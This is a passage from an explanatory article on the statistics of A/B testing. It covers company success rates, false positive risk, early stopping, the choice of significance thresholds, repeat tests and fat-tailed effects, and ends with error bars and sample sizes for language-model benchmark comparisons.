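| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

They count an idea as a success if the organization believes it truly improved the organization's main measure. But they warn that the companies may have defined success differently, and that nobody knows the true rates. At Microsoft, a success was an idea that improved the measure it was designed to improve. The Google figure is the share of experiments that led to a change in the business. Kaushik's 20% is a rule of thumb, from his remark that companies are wrong about what customers want 80% of the time. Airbnb Search used a threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value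 between 0.01 and 0.10, so its 8% probably includes few false wins.

Microsoft's full rule of thumb, which *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a paper on predicting test results, also cites, is that a third of changes help, a third do nothing and a third do harm. Harmful changes almost never come out significantly better, so nearly all the false wins come from the third that do nothing. At 80% power, about 3% of Microsoft's wins would then be false, half the figure in the table.

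More recent figures are similar. In 2024, Kohavi put the median success rate at 10%, and Kohavi and Chen wrote that rates of about 10–20% are the most common. Popular designs don't seem to do much better. Two of the eight large tests of rounded buttons and three other patterns produced significant wins.

*Squoosh Bench* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with the new version winning 137 of 318 website tests, or 43%. The collection is used to evaluate a model that forecasts test results, and it leaves out 94 tests that ran for three weeks or less. Only 21% of its tests were inconclusive, far fewer than we would expect from a company that kept every test it ran. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how often new ideas work.

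### From the win rate to the base rate

A company can't observe its base rate directly. It observes its win rate, the share of tests with a significant improvement, which includes useless changes that got lucky and leaves out working changes that the tests missed:

**win rate = power·s + α(1−s)**

Solving for s gives

**s = (win rate − α) / (power − α)**

Suppose a company ran 1,000 tests with 80% power and α at 0.025, and 100 of them won. The share of changes that work, s, is then 0.075/0.775, or about 9.7%. So about 97 of the changes work, and the tests detected about 77 of them. The other 23 wins came from the 903 changes that don't work, so about 23% of the wins are false.

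In this case the win rate and the base rate nearly agree, because the 23 false wins roughly offset the 19 or so working changes that the tests missed. They differ more at much lower or higher win rates. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests had won, s would be 3.2%, and about 24 of the 50 wins, or 48%, would be false. If 25 had won, the company would have no evidence that any of its ideas worked. If 200 had won, the estimate would be that about 226 changes work.

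The formula needs a figure for power, which companies often misjudge because they don't know how large their real effects are. Here is what the same win rates imply at different levels of power:

| Win rate | 80% power: base rate | 80% power: wins that are false | 50% power: base rate | 50% power: wins that are false | 20% power: base rate | 20% power: wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
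| 5% | 3% | 48% | 5% | 47% | 14% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 23% | 16% | 21% | 43% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% | 10% | 37% | 8% | 100% | 0% |

A mistake about power can make a company's estimate of its base rate badly wrong. A company that wins 10% of its tests and believes it has 80% power, when it really has 20%, will think that 10% of its ideas work when 43% do. The share of wins that are false changes much less, and it falls as power falls. In the table of company success rates, that share rose as power fell, because the base rate was fixed and weaker tests found fewer of the working ideas. Here the number of wins is fixed, so lower power means that more of the ideas must have worked, which leaves fewer failed ideas to produce false wins.

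This gives the company an upper limit on its share of false wins that doesn't depend on power. If it wins 10% of its tests and α really is 0.025, at most 23% of its wins are false, the share it would have with perfect power. Schimmack and Bartoš used the same kind of limit for clinical trials.

Small companies run too few tests to measure their win rate precisely. A company with 20 wins in 200 tests has an observed win rate of 10%, but its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. At 80% power, the share of its wins that are false could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. With 200 wins in 2,000 tests, the range for that share narrows to about 20% to 26%.

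An error in α distorts these estimates the most. Optimizely's default threshold was 0.10 when Kohavi wrote about it in 2024, and he thought that too high for customers who win so few of their tests. VWO, another company that sells testing software, has reported that one test in eight wins. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, that win rate would mean that 13% of the changes work and 17% of the wins are false. At the same win rate and power, a threshold of 0.10 would mean that 10% work and 36% of the wins are false.

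Kohavi and Chen offer several ways to estimate the true success rate from the observed win rate, and they apply them to Expedia and Optimizely. When a reader of the earlier paper asked how to do this, Kohavi suggested the formula above for companies that run their tests at a consistent level of power. He also suggested repeating results near the threshold. A company could check the formula by repeating all of its wins. If 23 of 100 wins are false, about 62 should win again in new tests with 80% power, compared with 80 if none are false.

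Kohavi and Chen also warn against treating ideas and experiments as the same thing, because a team often tests several versions of one idea. If each version independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 27%, so the success rate per idea can look much better than the rate per experiment. Testing three versions of a useless idea also raises the chance of a false win from 2.5% to about 7%. A company that counts wins per idea and ignores the failed versions should use 7% as its false positive rate.

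The formula covers only false wins that come from chance. Kohavi's team found that nine out of ten very large improvements came from mistakes such as faulty data, and a small p-value does not protect against those.

### What thousands of Optimizely tests suggest

The companies in Kohavi's table reported their own success rates. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, by Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte, instead estimates the share of useless changes from the test results of many companies that used the same platform. Their data cover 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and three different estimation methods gave these shares of false findings:

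| Significance threshold (two-sided) | Significant results that are false |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28–37% |
| 0.05 | 18–25% |

Berman and Van den Bulte conclude that decision makers should expect one in five changes that reach significance at the 0.05 level to have no effect once launched.

The 70% is compatible with the 90% failure rate at Netflix or Booking.com because the other 30% of effects include harmful ones. If half of that 30% are improvements, 15% of changes work, which is in the middle of the usual range. By the formula, the company would win about 7–10% of its tests.

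Berman and Van den Bulte blame false wins much more on useless changes than on low power, which seems one-sided given their own numbers. With 70% of effects at zero and α at 0.05, 18–25% of significant results being false implies an average power of only about 35–53%. Raising the power to 80% would cut the false share to about 13%, and perfect power would cut it to about 10%, so low power accounts for roughly half of it. Companies can usually do more about power than about the quality of their ideas, though it takes time.

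The 70% figure has since become a standard input for other arguments. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) uses it to argue that companies tracking many measures in each test should use the strict Bonferroni correction. With so many null effects, the argument goes, the extra findings from the looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure are more often false. That is true, but it doesn't make Benjamini–Hochberg worse at picking experiments. If the measures are independent, both procedures have about a 5% chance of declaring a finding in an experiment where nothing works. Benjamini–Hochberg is more likely to detect an effect in an experiment where something does work, so the share of winning experiments in which nothing works is slightly lower. The better argument for Bonferroni is that a false finding on some particular measure may do harm.

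Basu and Berman show that the share of discoveries that are false rises quickly with the share of useless changes. In their simulations, where 80% of effects were null, up to half of the discoveries were false without correction for multiple testing.

### Stopping when the result looks good

These calculations assume that the experimenter decides in advance when a test will end. Many testing tools let people watch results arrive and stop whenever they like, and each check gives a useless change another chance to look significant. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) finds that analysing the data three times, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%.

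A company that wins 10% of its tests and believes that α is 0.025 would calculate, at 80% power, that 23% of its wins are false. If its experimenters look at each test three times, α is about 0.055, counting only improvements. With power still at 80%, the same 10% win rate then means that only 6% of its ideas work and 52% of its wins are false.

*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people really do this, using data on 2,101 experiments that began on Optimizely in April 2014. The platform's dashboard displayed a "chance to beat the baseline", which was 1 minus the one-sided p-value, so the label repeated the usual misreading of p-values. By default, the dashboard declared the new version a winner when this figure reached 95%, which corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 0.10.

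The researchers had daily results for every experiment, so they could compare tests just below the cutoff with tests just above it. Tests at 94.9% and 95.1% provide practically the same evidence, and differ mainly in whether the dashboard labels them winners. If experimenters are much more likely to stop the test at 95.1%, the label or the cutoff must be the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

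Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of experimenters whose results came near the cutoff stopped for this reason. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a later version of the paper, reports that about 73% stopped just when a positive effect reached the cutoff, and raises the estimated share of useless changes from 73% to 75%. Early stopping increased the share of false discoveries from 33% to 42% in the first version and from 33% to 40% in the later one. Both increases are smaller than the simulation of three looks would suggest, and even without early stopping a third of the significant results were false.

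They suggest two reasons for the behaviour. Some experimenters don't know that checking repeatedly is a problem. Others benefit from positive results, such as an agency that tests its own designs for a client. Berman and colleagues calculate that each false discovery makes a company miss a further improvement of 1.95% if it stops looking for something better once it thinks it has found a winner. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, because a company that keeps testing loses much less.

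*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* found almost none of this behaviour in 2,482 tests that 245 online retailers ran on a different platform between 2014 and 2017. That platform also encouraged early stopping, since it moved a result from a "pending" list to an "actionable" one when the p-value fell below 0.05. If retailers had stopped at that moment, unusually many final p-values would lie just under 0.05. The researchers saw little or no such excess, and their simulations showed that the method would very probably have detected even a modest amount of early stopping.

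The two studies don't contradict each other directly, because they cover different platforms and customers, and one has daily data while the other has only the final p-values. The retailers mostly tested the share of visitors who buy, while Berman and colleagues looked at clicks anywhere on the page, which may not have been what the experimenters cared about. Early stopping seems to be common in some places and rare in others, so a company has to check its own logs for it before trusting its α.

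In 2015, Optimizely introduced methods that let people check results during a test without raising the error rate. Its older data are therefore a poor guide to how much early stopping inflates errors on the platform today, but the new methods did not improve the ideas people test.

### Does the risk belong on a single test?

Kohavi and colleagues recommend that testing software show the false positive risk next to the p-value. Georgi Georgiev, who created the testing software Analytics Toolkit, disagrees. In Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing*, he argues that the published figures are wrong and that the measure would be of little use even if they were right.

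Georgiev first objects that companies' success rates are really win rates, which include false wins and leave out missed successes. Kohavi replies that the rates in the table are assumed to be true success rates. Even if Georgiev is right about some of them, the correction is small for success rates near 10%, where the false positive risk at 80% power rises from 22.0% to 22.6%. It is larger for Airbnb Search, where 26% would become 29%.

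Georgiev also objects that the formula needs the average power over all real effects, not the power to detect one particular effect. He is right, but this matters less if a company calculates the share of false wins from its win rate, because the result then hardly depends on power.

His main complaint is about what counts as a useless change. The typical estimated effect was about zero both in the 1,001 A/B tests he analysed and in another published collection, so he infers that about half of all changes do at least some good. In a simulated example with 20 million users per version, harmful or useless changes win 0.4% of the time and helpful ones 35%, so only 1.2% of wins are false.

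Georgiev's 1.2% is the chance that a winning change has no benefit at all, while Kohavi's 22% also includes changes that do next to nothing. Georgiev's definition suits a company that only wants to avoid harm, but a company that pays to build and maintain each change needs to know whether the benefit is worth the cost.

He also treats the spread of the estimated effects as the spread of the true ones, without removing the noise as Van Zwet and colleagues did for the clinical trials. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the tests have a standard error of 0.8, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 1.0. Simulating tests from that wider spread makes the effects of changes look larger than they are, so wins look more likely to be real than they are.

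Georgiev's argument about single tests doesn't depend on any of these numbers. He points out that the false positive risk of one test combines its p-value with information about other tests, so it adds no information about that test beyond the p-value. If most of the company's earlier changes had no effect, the calculation will be biased against a new change that has a large effect.

The record of similar changes is relevant to a manager deciding whether to launch a change, even though it comes from outside the test. Suppose a launch costs $20,000 and brings in $25,000 if the change works and nothing if it doesn't. With Microsoft's false positive risk of 5.9%, launching after a significant result brings in about $23,500 on average, so the company should go ahead. With Airbnb Search's risk of 26.4%, it brings in $18,400 on average, so the company should not launch, even if its test result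 is identical to Microsoft's.

Georgiev recommends that companies weigh risks and rewards instead of using the false positive risk, but to do that they need the probability that a change is useless, or something equivalent. Basu and Berman's method uses this probability to rank changes by expected profit. Georgiev is right that companies shouldn't decide anything from the 22% or 26% alone, partly because these figures ignore the test's exact p-value.

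Some tools include the success rate of past experiments in the analysis of a new test, so users don't have to combine it with the p-value themselves. In *Trustworthy Analysis of Online A/B Tests*, a talk about Microsoft's experimentation platform, Deng (2017) blames the platform, not its users, for misread p-values. He proposes estimating the share of useless changes from past experiments and using it to compute the probability that a new change works.

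*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a version that remains valid when experimenters watch the results as they arrive. The company estimates the base rate s from its past tests. During a new test, it keeps calculating

**(1 − s) + s × Bayes factor**

and declares a finding when this reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 0.05. With a base rate of 10%, the Bayes factor has to reach 191, and the chance that the finding is false is then at most 4.5%. With a base rate of 33%, a Bayes factor of 59 is enough. A team at a company whose ideas seldom work therefore needs about three times as much evidence. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate of s.

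### Which record applies to the next change

Deng asks whether past experiments are a good basis for judging new ones. His method ignored the type of experiment, the type of change and the team's confidence in the change. A company with enough experiments can separate them by type.

Confidence in an idea is a weaker guide to its success than it seems. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, fifteen practitioners with at least two years of experience tried to pick the winner in 50 pairs of web pages, each from a test with a significant winner. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. In an earlier survey by Kohavi, more than 200 practitioners guessed the outcomes of eight tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody did, and the average was 2.3. A team that feels sure of its idea should probably still start from the company's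 average success rate.

A reliable forecast would justify a different starting probability. In *Squoosh Bench*, the UX-1 model favoured the new version in 126 of the 318 tests, and the new version won 118 of those. UX-1 favoured 86% of the versions that won and 4% of those that didn't, so being favoured multiplies the odds of a win by about 19. A significant result at 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 multiplies them by 16. If UX-1's rates held at a company where 10% of changes win, a change that it favoured would have about a 68% chance of winning, and one that it didn't favour would have less than a 2% chance.

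A model that forecasts the results of past tests may be remembering them rather than predicting them. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* excluded practitioners who had studied the published cases, because they would have answered from memory. A company can rule out recall by having the model forecast the company's own tests before they run.

Georgiev also objects that a company trying to lower its false positive risk might refuse to test risky ideas or launch dull ones without a test. Either would lower the figure but harm the company. Mayo similarly complains that scientists in fields with safe hypotheses would look good without earning it. Georgiev's objection is a good reason not to reward teams for a low false positive risk.

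Rewards change what teams test, sometimes for the better. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) compares A/B tests at Amazon before and after part of the company stopped using raw scores, which reward lucky results along with real ones. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, but the tests were larger, and their standard errors fell by more than 30%. Teams apparently also tried bolder changes, since the standard deviation of true effects was around 60% higher on one measure and roughly twice as high on another, although the second estimate is imprecise.

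The ratio of the spread of true effects to the standard error more than doubled on both measures. If the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1, the weight in the shrinkage formula would rise from 20% to 50%. A company that kept using its old record after such a change would shrink its new results far too much, so it needs to re-estimate the spread whenever it changes how it rewards its teams.

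## Choosing a threshold and deciding when to repeat a test

Acting on a result can require more or less evidence than believing it. For example, a company can sensibly adopt a change that probably does nothing if it is cheap to keep and might help a lot, while a regulator can sensibly reject a drug that probably works if approving a useless one would do serious harm. The base rate matters in both cases, but so do the consequences of each kind of mistake.

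### The proposal to use 0.005

In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2017), Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 in fields that use 0.05. Researchers would call results between the two thresholds "suggestive". *Questions and Answers* (2017), by Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues, explains that the stricter threshold is meant only for new discoveries, meaning effects not yet demonstrated by multiple studies.

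One argument for lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 is that a p-value of 0.05 can raise the odds of an effect at most about 2.5 times, according to the bound on the Bayes factor. The other is that base rates can make many significant results false. If researchers test ten ideas that don't work for every one that does, at least 33% of results below 0.05 are false positives, even with perfect power. With a threshold of 0.005, the minimum is 5%.

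Keeping 80% power at a threshold of 0.005 requires about 70% more participants than at 0.05, so the same budget pays for fewer studies. Benjamin and colleagues, quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance*, expect researchers to save more than the extra participants cost by wasting less on follow-up studies of false findings.

In the drug example, a budget that covers 1,700 drugs at a threshold of 0.05 covers 1,000 at 0.005. If 10% of the drugs work, the 0.05 threshold gives significant results for 136 working drugs and 77 useless ones, and the 0.005 threshold for 80 working drugs and about 5 useless ones. The stricter threshold finds 56 fewer working drugs but avoids 72 false positives. It is the better choice if following up a false positive is expensive, but not if a cheap second test would expose it.

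Lakens and 87 co-authors replied that researchers should justify a threshold for each study by weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from missed effects. They saw no reason why a limit on error rates should match a conventional level of the Bayes factor, and they warned that a stricter threshold misses more real effects unless samples are larger. They added that the calculation needs a base rate, which nobody had measured. Replication Index's *Empirical Standards for Statistical Significance* (2020) raises the same objection and favors estimating the share of false findings from published results instead.

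Such estimates can lead to a less strict threshold. For clinical trials in medical journals, Schimmack and Bartoš's figures are consistent with either a base rate of 25% and perfect power or a base rate of 53% and 50% power. In both cases, a threshold of about 0.02 would keep the share of false findings near 5% if the trials were otherwise sound.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Benjamin and colleagues want thresholds below 0.005 for exploratory research where very few ideas work, so they accept that one number doesn't suit every field. A common threshold has the advantage that researchers can't adjust it to fit their results. If researchers choose their own, as Lakens and colleagues want, they have to set it before they see the data.

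### What a repeat buys

A researcher can also keep the threshold of 0.05 and test the significant results again. In the drug example, 36% of the 125 significant results were false. If the pharmacologist repeats those trials at the same size, about 64 of the 80 working drugs and 2 of the 45 useless ones are significant again, so 3% of the results that are significant twice are false. Each significant result multiplies by 16 the odds that a drug works, so two significant results raise the odds from 1:9 to 256:9. If the repeat must also point in the same direction as the first trial, the false share is under 2%.

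The 125 repeats add 12.5% to the number of participants, and 16 of the 80 working drugs fail the second trial by chance. A single trial with the same overall error rates (a threshold of 0.0025 and 64% power) would need 46% more participants per drug than the first trial. Repeating needs fewer because the extra participants go only to drugs that had a significant first trial. The participants needed for 1,000 larger trials at 0.005 would be enough for first trials of about 1,500 drugs plus repeats, which would give significant results for 97 working drugs and 3 useless ones, instead of 80 and 5.

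The pharmacologist can avoid most of the losses by making the repeats twice as large. About 78 working drugs then pass both trials, with 25% more participants in total. Single trials would need 84% more participants to do as well.

A failed repeat lowers the chance that a drug works, but not back to the original 10%. Of the drugs that pass the first trial and fail a second one of the same size, 27% work. Combining the data from both trials is better than counting passes. A drug with p = 0.001 in the first trial and p = 0.06 in the second has failed its repeat, but the two trials together give p = 0.0003.

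Kohavi argues for repeating tests, but his calculation understates the benefit. He squares the 22% risk that a significant improvement is false, which gives 4.8% for two false positives in a row. Squaring treats the repeat as a test of a new idea from the same pool. The repeat actually tests the same change, and a useless change has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement again. After two significant improvements at 80% power, the risk that the change is useless is about 0.9%.

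The second test also estimates the size of the effect better, because its estimate avoids the winner's curse as long as the company uses it whether or not the result is significant. When Bing added up its estimated gains, it subtracted 20% to correct for the exaggeration the winner's curse causes, and Kohavi reports that the total then matched Bing's results well.

Repeats have limits:

- A fault in the first test can recur. If the software counts some purchases twice, it will do so again in the repeat.
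- A repeat of a very small test has to be larger than the original. Vermeer and colleagues think that many of the earlier estimates for the popular web designs they tested again came from experiments with less than 50% power. Repeats of the same size would probably have failed even if the designs worked.
- Choosing the best of several versions and testing it again doesn't count as two successes. Some version always comes out best, even if none of them works, so the second test is the first real hurdle. Basu and Berman advise companies that work this way to correct for multiple testing all the same.

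### Repeating only the doubtful results

Kohavi says Bing's relevance team repeated every significant improvement. In a comment on the paper by Kohavi and colleagues, he says Airbnb Search used a threshold of 0.01 and repeated only the tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. Kohavi and Chen propose extending selected experiments instead, adding to the data already collected. Their procedure builds on group sequential testing, in which the experimenter plans in advance when to look at the data and sets stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated looks. They report fewer false positives and more power for a small increase in running time.

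The table compares such rules for a company that tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 work, and counts only improvements. A standard test has 80% power at 0.05. In the fourth row, a repeated test has to show an improvement with p below 0.05. The fifth row shows a simple form of extension, in which a doubtful test runs for twice as long and then needs p below 0.01 on all the data.

| Rule | Users needed, in standard tests | Working changes adopted | Useless changes adopted | Share false |
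|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt below 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| Adopt below 0.01 | 1,000 | 59 | 4.5 | 7% |
| Repeat every win below 0.05 | 1,103 | 64 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Adopt below 0.01, repeat from 0.01 to 0.10 | 1,069 | 82 | 5.5 | 6% |
| Adopt below 0.01, extend from 0.01 to 0.10 | 1,069 | 85 | 6.6 | 7% |
| One larger test, adopt below 0.005 | 1,700 | 80 | 2.3 | 3% |

The selective rules use 7% more users than a plain threshold of 0.05, but they adopt slightly more working changes and less than a third as many useless ones. They do better because a second test is most useful when the first result was unclear. It adds little after a result of p = 0.0001 and is seldom worth running after p = 0.6. Repeating every win gives the fewest false wins but loses a fifth of the real improvements that the first test found.

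Extending a test works only if the company plans the extension in advance. An experimenter who extends a test because p is 0.07, and then accepts any p below 0.05, raises the false positive rate by checking repeatedly.

### When false wins cost little

These rules are all meant to keep useless changes out, which may not be worth the effort. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)*, a 2014 blog post by the engineer Erik Bernhardsson, compares website tests with drug trials. A useless drug with side effects harms people, while a useless button colour leaves the company with the wrong colour and a little extra code. He concludes that even a company that runs its A/B tests badly probably benefits from them.

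Bernhardsson also says that most product tests start from strong hypotheses and that few show negative results. The success rates of about 10% at many companies contradict this. His main argument still holds, though, because if adopting a useless change really does no harm, it doesn't matter how common such changes are.

The main disagreement is over whether false positives cost anything. Kohavi and Chen say they are expensive in much of the software industry, and Kohavi wouldn't launch most changes with no significant effect, because each one adds code to maintain. He also shows that the answer depends heavily on the size of the company. A 0.2% improvement is worth about $12 million a year to Bing but only $10,000 to a startup with revenue of $5 million, which may be less than the cost of maintaining the change.

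The best threshold follows from these costs. Suppose that 10% of a company's changes work, that its tests have 80% power at 0.05, and that a working change earns $100,000 after all expenses. The company should adopt a change whenever

**odds that the change works > loss from a useless change / gain from a working one**

If a useless change loses $50,000, the odds have to exceed 1:2. They start at 1:9, so the data must multiply them by at least 4.5, which happens when the change looks better and the p-value is about 0.053 or less. The same steps give the thresholds for other losses, and the results for 1,000 changes:

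| Loss from a useless change | Best threshold | Working changes adopted | Useless changes adopted | Share false | Profit | Profit with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.59 | 99 | 265 | 73% | $9.6m | $8.0m |
| $10,000 | 0.17 | 92 | 78 | 46% | $8.5m | $7.8m |
| $50,000 | 0.053 | 81 | 24 | 23% | $6.9m | $6.9m |
| $500,000 | 0.006 | 52 | 3 | 5% | $3.9m | −$3.3m |

If a tenth of the changes work, the usual threshold of 0.05 is almost exactly right when a useless change loses half of what a working one gains, and Benjamin's 0.005 is about right when the loss is five times the gain. If a third of the changes worked, the best threshold for a loss of $50,000 would rise from 0.053 to 0.16.

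In the first row, nearly three-quarters of the adopted changes do nothing, but adopting them is still the most profitable policy. The company shouldn't conclude that it has learned 364 things about its customers. Each of those changes needs a repeat test before a designer builds on it or publishes it as a pattern for others. Georgiev argues in the Analytics Toolkit article that the false positive risk is no use for setting thresholds. No fixed target for the risk suits every company, as Georgiev says, but the best threshold and the risk both depend on the base rate.

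Netflix and eBay researchers reached similarly lenient thresholds from their own records. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) models the true effects in a Netflix testing programme as normally distributed, with an average slightly below zero. If adopting a change costs nothing, the company should adopt it whenever its expected effect is positive. For a test with 5 million users, that means a one-sided threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In one simulation, insisting on 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of ideas and users.

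They found that 0.05 would be the best choice only if adopting each change took about a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. They think the first condition is realistic for some ideas. They also admit that costs are hard to measure, because each added change makes the product more complicated in ways that don't appear in any budget.

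*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), by David Goldberg and James Johndrow, puts the best one-sided threshold for a single test at eBay at 0.45. Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that the usual 0.05 can be partly defended because teams often modify a failed feature and test it again, and 0.45 divided by nine attempts is 0.05. They find this unsatisfactory, since a team on its ninth version also has eight earlier results to learn from.

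A company can use its past tests to check which launch rule would have served it best. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares three rules for launching changes on 123 past Netflix tests. Adding up the measured gains of the changes each rule selects would exaggerate them because of the winner's curse, so the researchers used cross-validation, which chooses the changes with one part of the data and measures their gains with another. One new rule would have returned over 33% more than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it. The improvement wasn't significant by the usual threshold, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but keeping the old rule would have meant choosing the one with the lower estimated return.

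### Rare, very large effects

So far we have assumed that the changes that work are all about equally good. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues examine what happens if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Such a distribution has fat tails, meaning that very large effects are much more common than a normal curve would predict.

A small test can detect an enormous improvement but not a small one. If most of the total gain comes from a few enormous successes, a company does better to spread its users over many small tests, because it then tries more ideas and misses fewer of those successes. If the gain comes mostly from ordinary improvements, a few large tests are better, because the result of a small test will seldom change anybody's mind.

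Azevedo and colleagues measure the tails by how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger. With a tail coefficient of 3, effects twice as large are eight times as rare. Below about 3, many small tests work better than a few large ones. *A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier draft of their paper, estimated a coefficient of 1.15 for Bing's main measure of successful searches, so effects twice as large were only about 2.2 times as rare. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains.

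The average test in the draft had about 20 million users. A test with 1 million would have captured an estimated 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%.

These estimates depend on a few tests. The draft covers 1,466 experiments, and its largest estimated improvement is 1.5%. Kohavi, citing a later version with 1,450 experiments, gives the largest as 0.28%. A few undetected mistakes, like those behind most of Microsoft's very large improvements, would make the tails look fatter than they are. Still, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a coefficient of about 1.3 for Bing, also far below 3.

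Small tests don't call for a lenient threshold. Their estimates are noisier, so a company needs to see a larger improvement before it adopts a change. Costs matter even more with fat tails, because a barely significant result probably comes from an ordinary idea with a tiny effect and some luck. For a typical Bing test, the 2019 paper gives these best thresholds:

| Cost of adopting a change, as an equivalent loss in the main measure | Standard errors above zero | One-sided p-value |
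|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 0.0085 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 0.00015 |

Bing's staff valued a 1% improvement in successful searches at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the 0.01% cost in the second row is a few million dollars. A cost five times as large raises the required number of standard errors by only half, because estimates that far from zero mostly reflect real effects.

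Sudijono and colleagues also recommended many small tests for Netflix, using a normal curve rather than one with fat tails, as long as the company has many more ideas to test. Both teams assume that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones. That may be nearly true at Bing, where about 20% of ideas in some areas failed a preliminary check by human raters, and the check seemed to predict the A/B results poorly. A company that has already tested its best ideas can't assume this. The advice also doesn't apply to every measure. Large tests are still better for Bing's two measures of long-run engagement, because their coefficients were near 4.

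## Testing changes to AI models and trials of AI tools

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also continually test changes, such as a new training method, a reworded prompt or a technique meant to stop the model from lying. They usually judge a change by comparing the model's scores with and without it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. This comparison is an experiment, but *evalci* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly treated the score as an exact measurement and published it without an error bar.

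### Where chance enters a benchmark score

Chance affects a score in three ways. The test includes only some of the questions the developers could have asked. The model generates its words partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. If the change involves training, the score also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

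*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the usual formulas for standard errors apply. Suppose one version of a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and another version answers 72% of a different 1,000. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The gap is about one standard error, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

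Usually both versions answer the same questions, so the experimenter should compare them question by question. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which version is better. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions, and the new version is right on 60 of those and the old one on 40. If the change did nothing, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, like each pair of patients in the five-pair trial, and a split of 60 to 40 is two standard errors from even. The scores are still 70% and 72%, but the gap between them is now twice as many standard errors as before. If the versions had disagreed on only 40 questions, with the new one right on 30 and the old one on 10, the gap would be more than three standard errors.

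Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, which gives a paired comparison 80% power to detect a difference of 3 points. His example assumes that the experimenter can see the probability the model gives to the right answer, which removes the randomness of the answers. If the experimenter instead marks one answer per question right or wrong, the comparison needs about 3,900 questions by his figures. Averaging ten answers to each question would reduce that to about 1,300. Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer, because that changes its behaviour and can triple the variation between questions.

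Related questions also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this with real models, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. DROP is therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

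Mistakes like this are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An experimenter who relies on them and uses a threshold of 0.05 will get significant results for 24% to 43% of changes that have no effect. If 10% of the changes tested work, and the tests would have 80% power with correct standard errors, about 70 to 80% of the significant results will be false, compared with 36% if the standard errors were correct.

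Safety techniques are often hard to test because they target behaviour that is already rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of its answers, and a new technique halves that rate. An experimenter needs about 4,700 answers from each version for 80% power, and would expect about 47 harmful answers from the old version and 23 from the new one. The rule of thumb that Kohavi and colleagues used to calculate their 41,642 visitors gives about 6,300, because it assumes that the new version's results are as noisy as the old one's. With only 1,000 answers from each version, the experimenter would expect 10 harmful answers from the old version and 5 from the new one, and would detect the improvement at most a quarter of the time. If the harmful behaviour occurs in 0.1% of answers, the experimenter needs ten times as many answers.

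Pairing helps here too, if both versions fail on the same prompts. If the new version fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, about 1,600 prompts are enough.

### How many changes to a model work

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure how many published improvements hold up. The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all language models, and researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to it. Narang and colleagues rebuilt many of these in one codebase and ran a shortened training of each one five times to see how much the results varied by chance. Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or inventions that came from the same codebase.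 The six inventors who answered a request to check the code all confirmed that it was right, so coding errors probably don't explain the failures.

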